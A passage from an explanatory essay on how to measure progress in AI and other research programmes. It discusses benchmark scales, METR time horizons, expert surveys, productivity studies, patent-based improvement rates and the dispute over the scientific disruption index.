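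That assumption matters because benchmarks change along with the models they test. A test is useless for comparing models if they all fail or all pass it, so designers set the difficulty near what current models can do. In a note on the limits of time horizons, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) writes that his team mostly makes tasks that models can't yet do but might manage in a year or two. If capability were levelling off while each new benchmark picked up smaller differences than the last, scores could keep climbing at the old pace, and the formula could detect the slowdown only by relying on the assumption about shapes.

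Lewis suspects that a similar effect, in the other direction, produced the acceleration that both charts show around 2024. Ho and colleagues estimate that the leading models' rate of improvement rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. Benchmarks released since the start of that year have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and many test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of the "reasoning" models that arrived in the same period. METR's task set combines a group of very short tasks with a group of longer ones, and the trend bends near the point where the two groups meet. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since a real acceleration could have produced the same patterns. But if he is right, the agreement between the two charts is much weaker confirmation of an acceleration than it appears.

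Epoch AI makes the stronger claim that, in theory, a ten-point increase should be equally "impressive" anywhere on its scale. The available check gives some reason to doubt this. When Ho and colleagues included older models, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came out as possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many people had been less impressed by it. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 dulled the effect, or that sparse data made the early estimates unreliable. Either could be true, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether the scale or the public was wrong.

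### Equal multiples, unequal gains

Hours at least have a true zero and a fixed unit, but each doubling of the time horizon is not necessarily an equal gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested whether it is, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the curve and required only that longer tasks not become easier.

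The curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, a span of nearly four doublings. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

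On all twelve measures, this version predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight-line version did. The improvement came mostly from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual systems it was too small to distinguish from chance.

Nguyen and Fithian object to reading equal multiples as equal gains, but they don't dispute the observed exponential trend. The horizon estimates don't use the systems' release dates, so the method can't have produced the growth over time. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the relation could flatten or steepen again beyond 30 hours, where METR has no tasks.

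One of their side results supports Lewis. They plotted each system's estimated ability directly, without converting it into human time. After they stretched and shifted the numbers to fit, the plot was almost identical to METR's. These abilities are on the same kind of scale as Elo ratings, and they have risen roughly in a straight line. The exponential appears when 2 is raised to the power of these abilities.

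### Tying the scale to something people want

The natural reply is to replace capability with a quantity that matters in its own right, such as hours of work, cost or errors. Hardness is a similar case. The Mohs scale only ranks minerals, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* mentions that the Brinell, Vickers and Knoop tests put hardness on ratio scales. These tests press a hard tip into the material and measure the dent. An engineer can then say that one steel is twice as hard as another, provided that resistance to denting is the kind of hardness the engineer needs.

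The time horizon does the same for AI by measuring progress in hours. It is then a factual question whether the length of task that systems complete half the time multiplies by a constant factor each year. The record may be too short to answer it, as Moss (2026) argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* after fitting four different shapes equally well. More data could settle the question.

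The answer also depends fairly little on who is timed. If experts are always ten times faster than contractors, timing experts instead makes every horizon ten times shorter but doesn't change the doubling time. If the experts' advantage grows with the length of the task, so that their time rises only as the square root of the contractors' time, growth is still exponential but the doubling time goes from 207 days to 414. Errors confined to one part of the range of task lengths matter more. Kwa writes that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so METR could be misjudging how much the trend sped up in 2025. Alexander Barry, in another note from METR (2026), calculates that 80% of the estimated lengths are within a factor of four of the true ones, which is a wide margin of error.

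A harder problem is that task length doesn't directly measure how much work AI will take over, which is usually what people want to know. Kwa says that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. A system that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes longer to fix. Lewis points out that horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of software engineers found effects on their productivity between −20% and +20%, with many caveats. Horizons also depend on the kind of work, and Kwa reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight.

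The most useful measure of progress can depend on the user's purpose. Imagine a system whose success rate rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9% in successive years. The success rate is levelling off, but the average number of tasks between failures is growing exponentially, from 10 to 100 to 1,000. If a person checks every result anyway, the success rate is the more useful measure, because the checker's work barely changes after the second year. For anyone who wants to leave the system unattended, the number of tasks between failures is more useful.

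Lewis considers money the least bad measure because a price records what an improvement is worth to somebody. He notes that AI companies' revenue is growing roughly exponentially, while effects on employment remain hard to see. A commenter on his essay who liked the revenue measure added that, if the trend continued, Anthropic would earn as much as the rest of the world combined in about three years. A proper unit makes the shape of past progress a factual question, but it doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue.

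The shape of a trend describes only the quantity being measured. A programme that aims to understand neural networks could record how many researcher-hours it takes to explain one behaviour of a model, and find that the number halves every year. It could still not know how many explanations amount to understanding a network. To judge progress towards that goal, it would need to know how the goal relates to the hours per explanation, and a young programme has little evidence about that.

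### What survives a change of scale

Stevens's principle gives a way to sort the claims. Whatever stays true under every order-preserving change of scale needs no agreed unit.

If one system is ahead of another on a measure, it is still ahead after any such change of scale, and a programme that has stalled on one scale has stalled on all of them. The date on which a programme crosses a threshold also stays the same. The chess player draws level with the opponent in year 8 in every column of the table. Time lags do not change either, because "This laboratory reached the level eighteen months after that one" compares two dates and does not depend on the vertical scale. The same is true of relative speed between two fixed milestones. If one group took four years to get from the first to the second and another group took two, the second group was twice as fast between them.

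An ordinal scale doesn't show whether a single group has sped up from one stretch to the next. If the group took four years to reach its first milestone and two more to reach its second, it has sped up only if the milestones are about equally far apart, and an ordinal scale doesn't measure those distances. The size of a lead, the doubling time and the fraction done depend on distances too. For example, in year 8 the chess player is halfway to a 400-point lead when measured in Elo, but 9% of the way there when measured in odds.

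Rankings of models are reliable only within one measure. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that uses images, so changing the mix of tests can change which model leads. Small leads can also come from the way the score is calculated. When Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, so it would have ranked lower despite doing strictly better. This happened because the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Kwa advises against caring whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

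A forecast of when a threshold will be crossed depends on the scale, even though the actual date does not. Suppose that in year 8 we want to predict when the chess player's odds of winning will reach 10 to 1. Extending a straight line through the ratings gives eight more years, while extending one through the odds, which have risen from 0.1 to 1, gives eighty. Both forecasts use the same games, so choosing between them requires a reason to expect steady gains in one measure rather than the other.

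## Asking experts how much of the work is done

When a research programme has no agreed measure of progress, a forecaster can ask people who know it well what fraction of the way to its goal it has come. AI researchers have answered this question since 2012. Their answers imply that AI will match human ability in a few decades or in nearly four centuries, depending on who answered.

### Dividing the years by the distance covered

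The economist Robin Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he attended a conference in his old specialty, reasoning with probabilities. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he estimated that the specialty had come 5–10% of the way to human-level ability in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others with twenty years in the field roughly agreed. Until 2017 he kept asking experts in other parts of AI for similar estimates, mostly at talks and workshops.

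The forecast for the total time is the number of years spent divided by the fraction of the distance covered. If twenty years covered 10% of the distance, the whole distance takes 20 ÷ 0.10 = 200 years, which leaves 180. If they covered 5%, it takes 400 years, which leaves 380. This assumes a constant pace, so Hanson also asked whether progress had sped up or slowed down. He wanted people to judge their field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can define a field around whatever went well.

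The answers varied a lot. Wendy Hall thought that computer-assisted training had come less than 1% of the way, which implies a total of more than 2,000 years. Claire Cardie gave 20% for natural language processing in 2013, leaving 80 years, and Henry Kautz gave 10% for language in 2016, leaving 180. Their estimates differ by a century, though they cover much the same subject. Peter Norvig answered partly in words, saying that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from "not usable to usable", which can't be converted into a number of years.

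### Why newcomers gave shorter forecasts

A larger survey of machine-learning researchers in 2016 put a similar question. It described three points: where the respondent's area stood when they started working in it, where it stood now, and where software would have roughly human-level ability at the area's tasks. Respondents estimated how much of the distance from the first point to the last the area had covered. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies Hanson's division to both sets of answers. (HLAI is human-level AI.)

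| Respondents | Median years left, counted from 2020 |
|---|---|
| Hanson's sample (about 15 people) | 372 |
| 2016 survey, all usable answers (107 people) | 36 |
| At least 20 years in their subfield (8 people) | 142 |
| At least 10 years in their subfield (38 people) | 86 |
| Less than 10 years in their subfield (69 people) | 24 |
| Answering for machine learning as a whole | 32 |
| Answering for a narrower subfield | 44 |

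Hanson asked only people with twenty years' experience, which explains part of the gap between 372 and 36. The figure for similarly experienced people in the 2016 survey is 142, but that is based on only eight people. The two samples also covered different subjects, since the 2016 survey had nobody from analogical reasoning or knowledge representation. AI Impacts assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level, which could be wrong if some necessary subfield doesn't exist yet.

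Acceleration would produce this pattern. Suppose that a field's level doubles every five years and that human level is sixteen times the present one, so the field needs four more doublings, or twenty years. A researcher who started twenty years ago has seen the field cover just under 6% of the distance to human level, and at that average rate the rest would take another 320 years. For one who started five years ago, the figures are about 3% and another 150 years. Both forecasts are far too long, but the first is worse because it averages in more of the slow early years. Another possible explanation, which AI Impacts mentions, is that less experienced researchers overrate recent progress.

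In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress in their subfield was accelerating. In Hanson's sample, four of the nine people who answered (44%) said so. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists the answers he received by year, which is more informative than the percentage. Nobody reported acceleration in 2012, and all four reports came between 2014 and 2016. Three of those four people said it had begun only in the previous two to five years, when deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, was spreading through the field. The experts noticed the change fairly quickly, but it was not visible in a twenty-year average.

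The median from the whole 2016 survey implies that machines will reach human level in 2056. The same respondents also gave 2056 when asked for the date directly. This agreement may be weak confirmation, because other versions of the direct question gave less consistent answers and both figures may reflect the same hunch.

AI has already overtaken some of the experts' more specific expectations, though nobody can check a forecast for 2056 or 2392 yet. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast was that AI would take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In November 2026, mathematicians had a proof, made with AI, of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis.

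Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, explains why forecasts like these tend to be too late. He thinks extrapolation works reasonably well for tasks AI already does at some minimal level, but badly for tasks it can't do at all. For example, he reproduces a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could and couldn't do. Question answering, programming and mathematics aren't in it.

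### What 372 more years would take

Mark Xu, writing up interviews with Carl Shulman, argued against the 372-year figure in five premises, by working out the assumptions about computing power behind it.

1. A linear extrapolation assumes that the future will be like the past. If something was growing during the past period, the extrapolation assumes that it goes on growing.
2. Computing power for AI grew about a thousandfold during the twenty years that Hanson's experts were judging. Its price fell tenfold every 7.7 years, and the world economy grew by about 3.5% a year.
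3. If both trends continue for 372 years, the economy's growth multiplies the money available for training an AI system by 10⁵, and the falling price multiplies what the money buys by 10⁴⁸. Together they give 10⁵³ times more computing power.
4. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 10²³ arithmetic operations. The largest training run at the end of the period would therefore use about 10⁷⁶.
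5. Evolution produced human intelligence with far less. Erdil, using thermodynamic limits, puts the most that evolution could have used at 10⁴⁵.

Anyone who accepts the extrapolation must therefore believe that human-level AI could need 10³¹ times more computation than evolution had available. Xu and Shulman find this absurd and reject the constant pace. They acknowledge that prices couldn't fall that far, because the trend would exceed physical limits. But they also left out the growing share of the economy that goes to AI, which would have made the total even larger.

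Xu and Shulman suggest that the fraction of work experts report as done behaves like a sum of money earning compound interest, rather than growing at a constant pace. Suppose one dollar grows at 10% a year until it reaches $10 billion. It takes 217 years to reach $1 billion, a tenth of the final sum, but only 24 more to reach $10 billion. Someone who multiplied the first 217 years by ten would expect the whole process to take about 2,170 years, roughly nine times the actual figure. If progress is measured in multiples instead, the dollar has to grow tenfold ten times, so it is a tenth of the way there when it reaches $10. That takes 24 years, and multiplying by ten gives the right answer.

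Xu and Shulman think experts judge AI on something like a linear scale and will report most of the progress near the end. They point out that chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of evolution's timespan and more than 90% of the growth in brain size. Yet people would probably rate a chimpanzee-level AI as much less than 90% of the way to human level.

Hanson did not respond to a draft of the argument, but his other writings suggest a reply. He has proposed that better algorithms come largely from better hardware, because researchers can then explore ideas that needed too much computing power to try before. He has also argued that exponential growth in hardware brings only roughly linear growth in automation. On this view, each equal step towards human level requires multiplying the computing power again, and 10⁵³ is the total for all the steps. The reply is consistent, but it does not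 explain why evolution reached human level with so much less computing power.

Another objection is that computing power may not be the bottleneck. Researchers with unlimited computers might still not know how to build a human-level AI, in which case the absurd total in the fourth premise would be irrelevant to how long they need. Grace and colleagues have some evidence on this. They asked researchers how much slower AI would have progressed over the previous decade with half as much of each of five inputs. The researchers thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, but they considered all five inputs important. Suspiciously many answered exactly 0% or 100%, so some may have misunderstood the question.

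The argument is also weaker against the shorter forecasts. By Xu and Shulman's method, 142 more years would imply training runs of about 10⁴³ operations, which is extreme but below Erdil's ceiling. Against the forecasts of several decades, they object that spending on AI had been growing too fast to continue. Computing power for the largest models had recently been rising tenfold a year, which nobody could sustain for thirty years. A linear forecast could therefore be too short, since progress that depended on rapidly growing inputs may slow when those inputs stop growing.

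### Whether researchers can sense their own speed

Surveys that ask researchers what fraction of the work is done rely on them to notice whether their field is speeding up. It is easier to test whether people notice a change in the speed of their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test, run for METR. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the experimenters decided at random whether the programmer could use AI.

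The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. Before starting, they had expected it to cut their working time by 24%, and after finishing, they believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning who had seen a description of the experiment had predicted savings of 39% and 38% respectively. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but the programmers were wrong to believe that AI had saved them time.

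These people were judging two-hour tasks they had just done themselves. Judging whether a whole field has sped up over twenty years seems harder, although it is a somewhat different skill, because a researcher can see that a field's results are improving without knowing how long one task would have taken with other tools.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. This time AI appeared to save the original group 18% of their time and the new group 4%, but neither result rules out a slowdown. METR (2026) explained in a February update that the design had stopped working. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants withheld some tasks for the same reason, and one admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours and a person in twenty.

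The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Timing became unreliable too, because some participants worked on something else while an AI agent did the task. METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger than it measured.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers and distinguished the speed of their work from its value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median estimates of the increase in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

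Respondents also thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, midway through the period when Becker and colleagues measured a slowdown. The two groups were different people doing different work, so the results don't directly contradict each other. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

Anthropic's staff have reported larger speed-ups. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* cites a March 2026 survey of 130 employees, whose median estimate was four times the output. The company considers that a little high. By October, staff in informal polls put their speed-up at about twelve times. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, says METR treated those polls as very loose evidence and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.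 METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check the estimate.

Twelve and two could both be right. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers' work is only one input to progress, because testing their ideas also takes computing power. She estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that researchers might have to work ten times faster to double the overall pace. So even an accurate answer about personal speed can be a poor guide to the programme's speed.

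A forecaster also cannot simply discount whatever experts report, because some close observers have underestimated the effect of AI, unlike the programmers in 2025, who overestimated it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

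### How to word the question

A survey can avoid some of these problems by asking everyone about the same several dates. The veteran in the earlier example could report how far the field had come towards human level at five-year intervals, giving 0.4, 0.8, 1.6, 3.1 and 6.3%. Readers could then see the doubling, which they can't see from the single figure of 6% in twenty years. Memories of past progress may be unreliable, so it is better to ask the same people again every few years.

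The survey also needs a written definition of the goal that stays the same each time it is run. *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that progress on AI keeps enlarging people's idea of what human-level AI involves. A researcher might answer 10% in one survey and 10% again five years later, despite real progress, because their standard had risen by as much.

To find out what the past pace depended on, a surveyor can ask experts how much the programme's staff, money and computing power grew over the period, and how much progress they would expect if these inputs stopped growing. Experts who agree that a field is 10% done may disagree completely about how much progress it would make without that growth.

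It also helps to ask respondents to list the remaining obstacles and mark which ones existing methods partly overcome and which nobody knows how to approach. This follows Erdil's distinction between tasks that AI does poorly and tasks that it can't do at all. In 1997, the heads of the genome-sequencing centres admitted that they didn't know where the next halving of costs would come from, which gave forecasters a specific uncertainty to investigate.

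Forecasts of dated milestones can be checked later. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored the 2016 survey's milestones and found six forecasts too early and six too late, mostly by small margins. But the answers still depend on how the question is worded. When Grace and colleagues asked for the year in which human-level AI would become 50% likely, the answer was 17 years away, but when they named future years and asked for the probabilities, the 50% point was 34 years away. They don't know which version is more accurate, so they gave each to half of their respondents and combined the results. Their respondents also expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but to be able to take over every occupation only by 2116.

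For questions about productivity, METR recommends asking about the value of work instead of its speed, defining value carefully, and surveying managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work. The number of respondents also matters. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model could not easily replace entry-level researchers, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but thought the survey was weak evidence for this, partly because the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

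For a programme that aims to understand neural networks, "What fraction of the work is done?" could become "In what year will it be 50% likely that a team can predict a new model's errors on an agreed test from its internal workings alone?" The survey would have to specify the test, the accuracy required and the time allowed. Respondents should also explain what prevents a team from doing this now, and whether their date depends on funding continuing to grow.

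## Indirect measures when a programme has no metric

A programme with no agreed measure of progress still leaves records that outsiders can count, such as working hours, dates, patents and papers. Some of these track progress towards the goal closely enough to be useful, though none measures it directly, and they don't depend on anyone's guess at how much of the work is done.

### The cost of repeating an old result

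One approach is to choose an early achievement, write down exactly what counts as achieving it, and have a competent group repeat it every couple of years with current methods. The measure is what each repetition costs. (METR's time horizon does the reverse, holding the success rate fixed while the task grows.)

Suppose a team spends 4,000 researcher-hours explaining how a small neural network adds numbers. Two years later another team explains a similar network in 2,000 hours, and two years after that a third team needs 1,000. Hours have a true zero, so they form a ratio scale and can distinguish linear from exponential progress. At these rates, 4,000 hours would produce one explanation in year 0, two in year 2 and four in year 4. If output per hour had risen linearly, 4,000 hours would have produced three in year 4, at about 1,333 hours each. By year 6 an explanation would take 500 hours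 on the exponential trend and 1,000 on the linear one, a difference that should be detectable even if the teams record their hours fairly inaccurately.

Money is harder to interpret, because prices change for reasons outside the programme. Suppose researchers cost $100 an hour and the first explanation also used $200,000 of computing, for a total of $600,000. In year 4 the team uses half as much computing at an eighth of the price, so it spends $100,000 on people and $12,500 on computing. The total has fallen 5.3-fold, halving about every 1.7 years. At year-0 prices, though, the repeat would have cost $200,000, a threefold fall that halves the total only every 2.5 years. The rest of the fall came from cheaper computing. A funder budgeting for next year needs the figure at current prices, but judging whether the programme itself is getting better requires the one at year-0 prices.

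The Human Genome Project's cost per finished letter was a measure of this kind. Manufactured goods have the longest records. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) reviews several decades of research on the cost and performance of technologies. It concludes that both usually follow an exponential with random fluctuations, and that apparent S-curves tend not to hold up over longer periods. People kept making these technologies for long enough to leave a record, so the pattern may be less common among technologies that failed.

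The measure doesn't require a product. *Rapid improvements with no commercial production* (Funk and Magee, 2015) examines 13 technologies whose cost and performance improved significantly before anyone made them commercially. Deliberate research produced the gains through new materials, process changes and smaller features. Funk and Magee picked technologies that had improved, so their cases show that progress before production is possible but not how often it happens.

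Repeating a result is also easier than finding it, because the second team knows that it can be done and which dead ends to avoid. The drop from the original discovery to the first repetition may therefore have little to do with the programme's methods, so it is safer to start the series with the first repetition. Each team should get a fresh example of the same difficulty, preferably chosen by an outsider, or somebody will build a tool that does only this one job. Even then, the series can mislead if the old result was a poor test of progress. For example, a group could become extremely quick at explaining small networks by a method that will never work on large ones.

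### Shrinking gaps between milestones

Researchers can also list milestones at the start of a programme and record when they reach each one. If the milestones are equal steps towards the goal, the gaps between the dates stay equal when progress is linear and shrink when it accelerates. If total progress doubles every year, a programme gets from 10% to 20% of its goal in 12 months, to 30% in another 7, to 40% in 5 and to 50% in 4. Gaps that halved at every step would mean growth faster than exponential.

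The steps are rarely equal, and on an ordinal scale there is no way to check. The best available remedy is to have several experts rate the size of each step before work begins, when nobody knows which will prove quick. Gaps can also shrink by chance, without any acceleration. If the steps are equally hard and each takes a random length of time, three gaps in a row will come out in shrinking order one time in six, and four gaps one time in 24.

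Choosing milestones in hindsight can make steady progress look like acceleration. If a programme has one useful result every year for 32 years, a historian writing in year 32 may know the recent results in detail and the early ones only in outline, and so list those from years 0, 16, 24, 28, 30 and 31. The gaps are 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years, and the programme seems about to speed up sharply. In year 16, the same historian would have listed years 0, 8, 12, 14 and 15, and the programme would have seemed about to speed up sharply then. Comparing lists written at different dates is therefore a good way to catch the error.

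A list made afterwards also omits milestones that nobody reached. A programme might have reached its past milestones at gaps of four years, two years and one year, then spent five years failing to reach the next. The original list shows that this programme has stalled, but a list of its past successes still shows acceleration.

Singh and colleagues give further reasons for avoiding lists of key inventions. The lists take a lot of labour and expert knowledge to compile, and they overrate single inventions when much of the progress came through a series of small ones. Milestones fixed in advance also overrate single advances, and people can interpret them generously. For example, "sequence the human genome" could have meant the draft of 2000 or the finished sequence of 2003.

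### Asking which of two discoveries matters more

People may find it easier to say which of two results is more important than to say how much of a field's work is done. To test whether science as a whole was slowing down, Collison and Nielsen (2018), in *Science is getting less bang for its buck*, asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field and say which was more important. A physicist might have to choose between the Compton effect, which won in 1927, and giant magnetoresistance, which won in 2007. According to a 2018 Slashdot post that quotes part of the article, 93 physicists compared 1,370 pairs, or about 15 each.

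Clancy explains in *Science is getting harder* that each decade's score was the probability that respondents would prefer a discovery from that decade to one from another decade. Recent decades did not score well above 50%, as they would have if discoveries had become steadily more important. In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor summarise the result as rough equality from the 1910s to the 1980s in physics, chemistry and medicine, while funding and the number of researchers grew enormously. Collison and Nielsen thought the 1970s and 1980s looked rather poor for physics.

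The survey compares the quality of the best work but not the quantity of good work, so it can't quite show that exponentially growing inputs have produced linear progress. The number of Nobel prizes doesn't grow with the number of good discoveries. If science now produced ten times as many discoveries of the same quality, the committees would still reward only a few a year, and a survey of winners would miss most of the increase.

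The graph for physics stops at the end of the 1980s because only three discoveries made since 1990 had won a prize by 2018. Collison and Nielsen take this shortage as a bad sign. Clancy reports that before the 1970s about 90% of prizes went to papers from the previous twenty years, and that by 2015 the share was close to 50%. But UnHerd suggested that the committees may be waiting longer to see which discoveries prove significant. The wait would also grow if more discoveries deserved a prize than there are prizes to give. So the delay is consistent with science either slowing down or speeding up.

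Hindsight is another difficulty. People have had a century to find uses for a discovery from the 1920s, which may make it look more important than an equally good one from the 1980s.

A young programme could avoid the prize problem by sampling ordinary results from each year. Twenty results make 190 pairs, and 13 experts could compare them all at the physicists' rate of about 15 pairs each, provided that nobody judges their own work. The answers would show whether the typical result is becoming more important, and the yearly number of results would supply the missing quantity. Even together, these would not give a doubling time, because turning preferences into distances raises the same problem as Elo ratings, where more discerning judges make the same difference look larger.

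### What a technology's patents predict

Patents have the best-tested link to the speed of progress. Singh and colleagues used them to estimate yearly improvement rates for 1,757 technologies, most of which have no long record of performance. They defined a technology as a set of inventions that serve one function using one body of knowledge. They found these sets by grouping patents that shared both an American and an international patent class. The sets cover 97% of the five million American patents in their data from 1976 to mid-2015.

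The prediction depends on a patent's centrality, which is high when many of the citation chains linking earlier patents to later ones run through it. Age and the citing habits of a field also affect centrality. To remove these effects, Singh and colleagues compared each patent's centrality with its centrality in 1,000 networks in which they had shuffled the citations, while keeping the number and age of each patent's citations the same. They then ranked the patents granted in each year from 0 to 1. If X is the average rank of a technology's patents three years after grant, the estimated improvement rate is

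k = e^(6.217X − 4.974) × e^(σ²/2)

where performance grows as e^(kt), and the last factor corrects for having fitted the formula to logarithms. Without that correction, an average rank of 0.5 gives 15% a year and 0.6 gives 29%.

The numbers in the formula come from 30 technologies with long performance records. *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* (Triulzi, Alstott and Magee, 2020) found that a close variant of the measure accounted for 64% of the variance in these technologies' improvement rates, a correlation of 0.8. The variant was also highly reliable in repeated tests on technologies left out of the fitting. An earlier measure, from *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015), had a correlation of 0.76.

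The estimated rates are a possible base rate for new technologies. They average 19% a year and range from 1.9% for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, a doubling time of 36 years, to 228.8% for managing computer networks, a doubling time of less than four months. More than 60% of the technologies improve by less than 12.5% a year, and only 201 improve faster than integrated circuits, for which Singh and colleagues give a rate of 36.5%.

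The twenty fastest technologies all involve software, and the same paper points out that people have rarely measured software performance over long periods. The highest estimates are therefore the hardest to check. A more basic limitation is that the formula assumes exponential growth and estimates only its speed, so it produces a growth rate even if a technology is not improving exponentially.

The method suits young programmes poorly. Singh and colleagues left out more than 11,000 groups with fewer than 100 patents each, and acknowledge that some of these may contain important emerging technologies. They also had to wait three years for citations to accumulate. Triulzi and colleagues avoided the wait by using the centrality of the older patents that a new patent cites. Mariani, Medo and Lafond (2018), in *Early identification of important patents through network centrality*, found that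 patents gather citations considerably more slowly than papers do, so important ones are hard to recognise early. A programme that aims to understand neural networks may also never patent anything.

A simple count of patents doesn't show how fast a technology is improving. Benson told MIT News that 3-D printing, with 300 to 500 patents, was improving as fast as semiconductors, which had about 150,000. Across the 1,757 technologies, the number of patents explains about 2% of the variation in estimated improvement rates. Singh and colleagues infer that ideas from other fields matter more than effort within a field. That inference goes a little far, because comparing technologies doesn't show what would happen if one of them got twice the money.

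### Papers multiply faster than discoveries

Narayanan and Kapoor report that the number of scientific papers doubles about every 12 years, while the measures of progress they collect are flat or falling. Paper counts are a better measure of how many people work in a field and what their employers reward than of progress. A university that promotes staff for publishing more will get more papers, whether or not it gets more discoveries. If a young programme's papers double every two years, its headcount may be doubling at the same rate.

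One way to look past the count is to ask how later researchers use each paper. In 2023 Park, Leahey and Funk published an analysis of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, using an index of disruption:

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

A paper's disruption score is (F − B) / (F + B + R), based on citations in the five years after it appears. F is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only its references. A paper with F = 10, B = 4 and R = 16 scores 6/30, or 0.2. The idea is that researchers who cite a disruptive paper no longer need to cite the work before it. Park and his co-authors found that average disruption had fallen steeply since the middle of the twentieth century. Narayanan and Kapoor interpret this to mean that the yearly number of breakthroughs stayed roughly constant while the number of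 papers grew exponentially.

If a paper has no references, B and R are zero, so a single citation gives it the index's maximum score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found 972,161 papers with that score in the original data. A fault in the plotting software had hidden them from the original charts. Without them, the decline for papers almost disappeared, and the decline for patents shrank.

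Holst and colleagues used a second, open database, in which nearly all the papers with a score of 1 had no recorded references. They opened 100 of these papers and found that 93 did cite earlier work, but the database had lost the references. Such gaps are more common in older records, so better record-keeping over the decades would look like declining disruption.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the decline remains in their data even after the critics' adjustment for papers without references. The remaining fall, 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, is nearly as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel winner's. They also criticised the open database because a fifth of it was editorials, books and other items that aren't research. Of the 100 papers the critics had opened, 48 were also in the database behind the 2023 study,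 and 45 of those had their references there. This weakens the claim that lost references caused the original result, though it doesn't explain why removing the top scores had such a large effect on the same data.

Nature published both sides in August 2026. By then the critics' paper had a milder title, "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption", according to VUB, the Brussels university where most of them work. Vincent Ginis, who led their research, says the correction doesn't show science becoming more groundbreaking either.

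Other critics object to the index itself. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) argues that it falls automatically as reference lists get longer, because every extra reference gives later papers another chance to count towards B or R. The Economist reports that this group's reanalysis found that disruption may have risen between 2005 and 2015. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) shows that small changes in the analysis can reverse a result. Review articles scored lower on average than the papers they reviewed, but slightly higher after the analysis excluded papers without references, which were under 2.5% of the total. Converting the scores to percentiles reversed the order again. Park and colleagues use percentiles for part of their reply, so some of the dispute may result from the choice of scale.

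The index also misses individual breakthroughs. Narayanan and Kapoor note that it doesn't count the paper on AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as disruptive. Park and colleagues cite studies that found rising disruption in young or fast-moving fields, including AI. But a new field has little earlier work to cite, and that alone could raise its scores. The index is a poor guide to whether a young programme is speeding up because its average is so sensitive to missing references.

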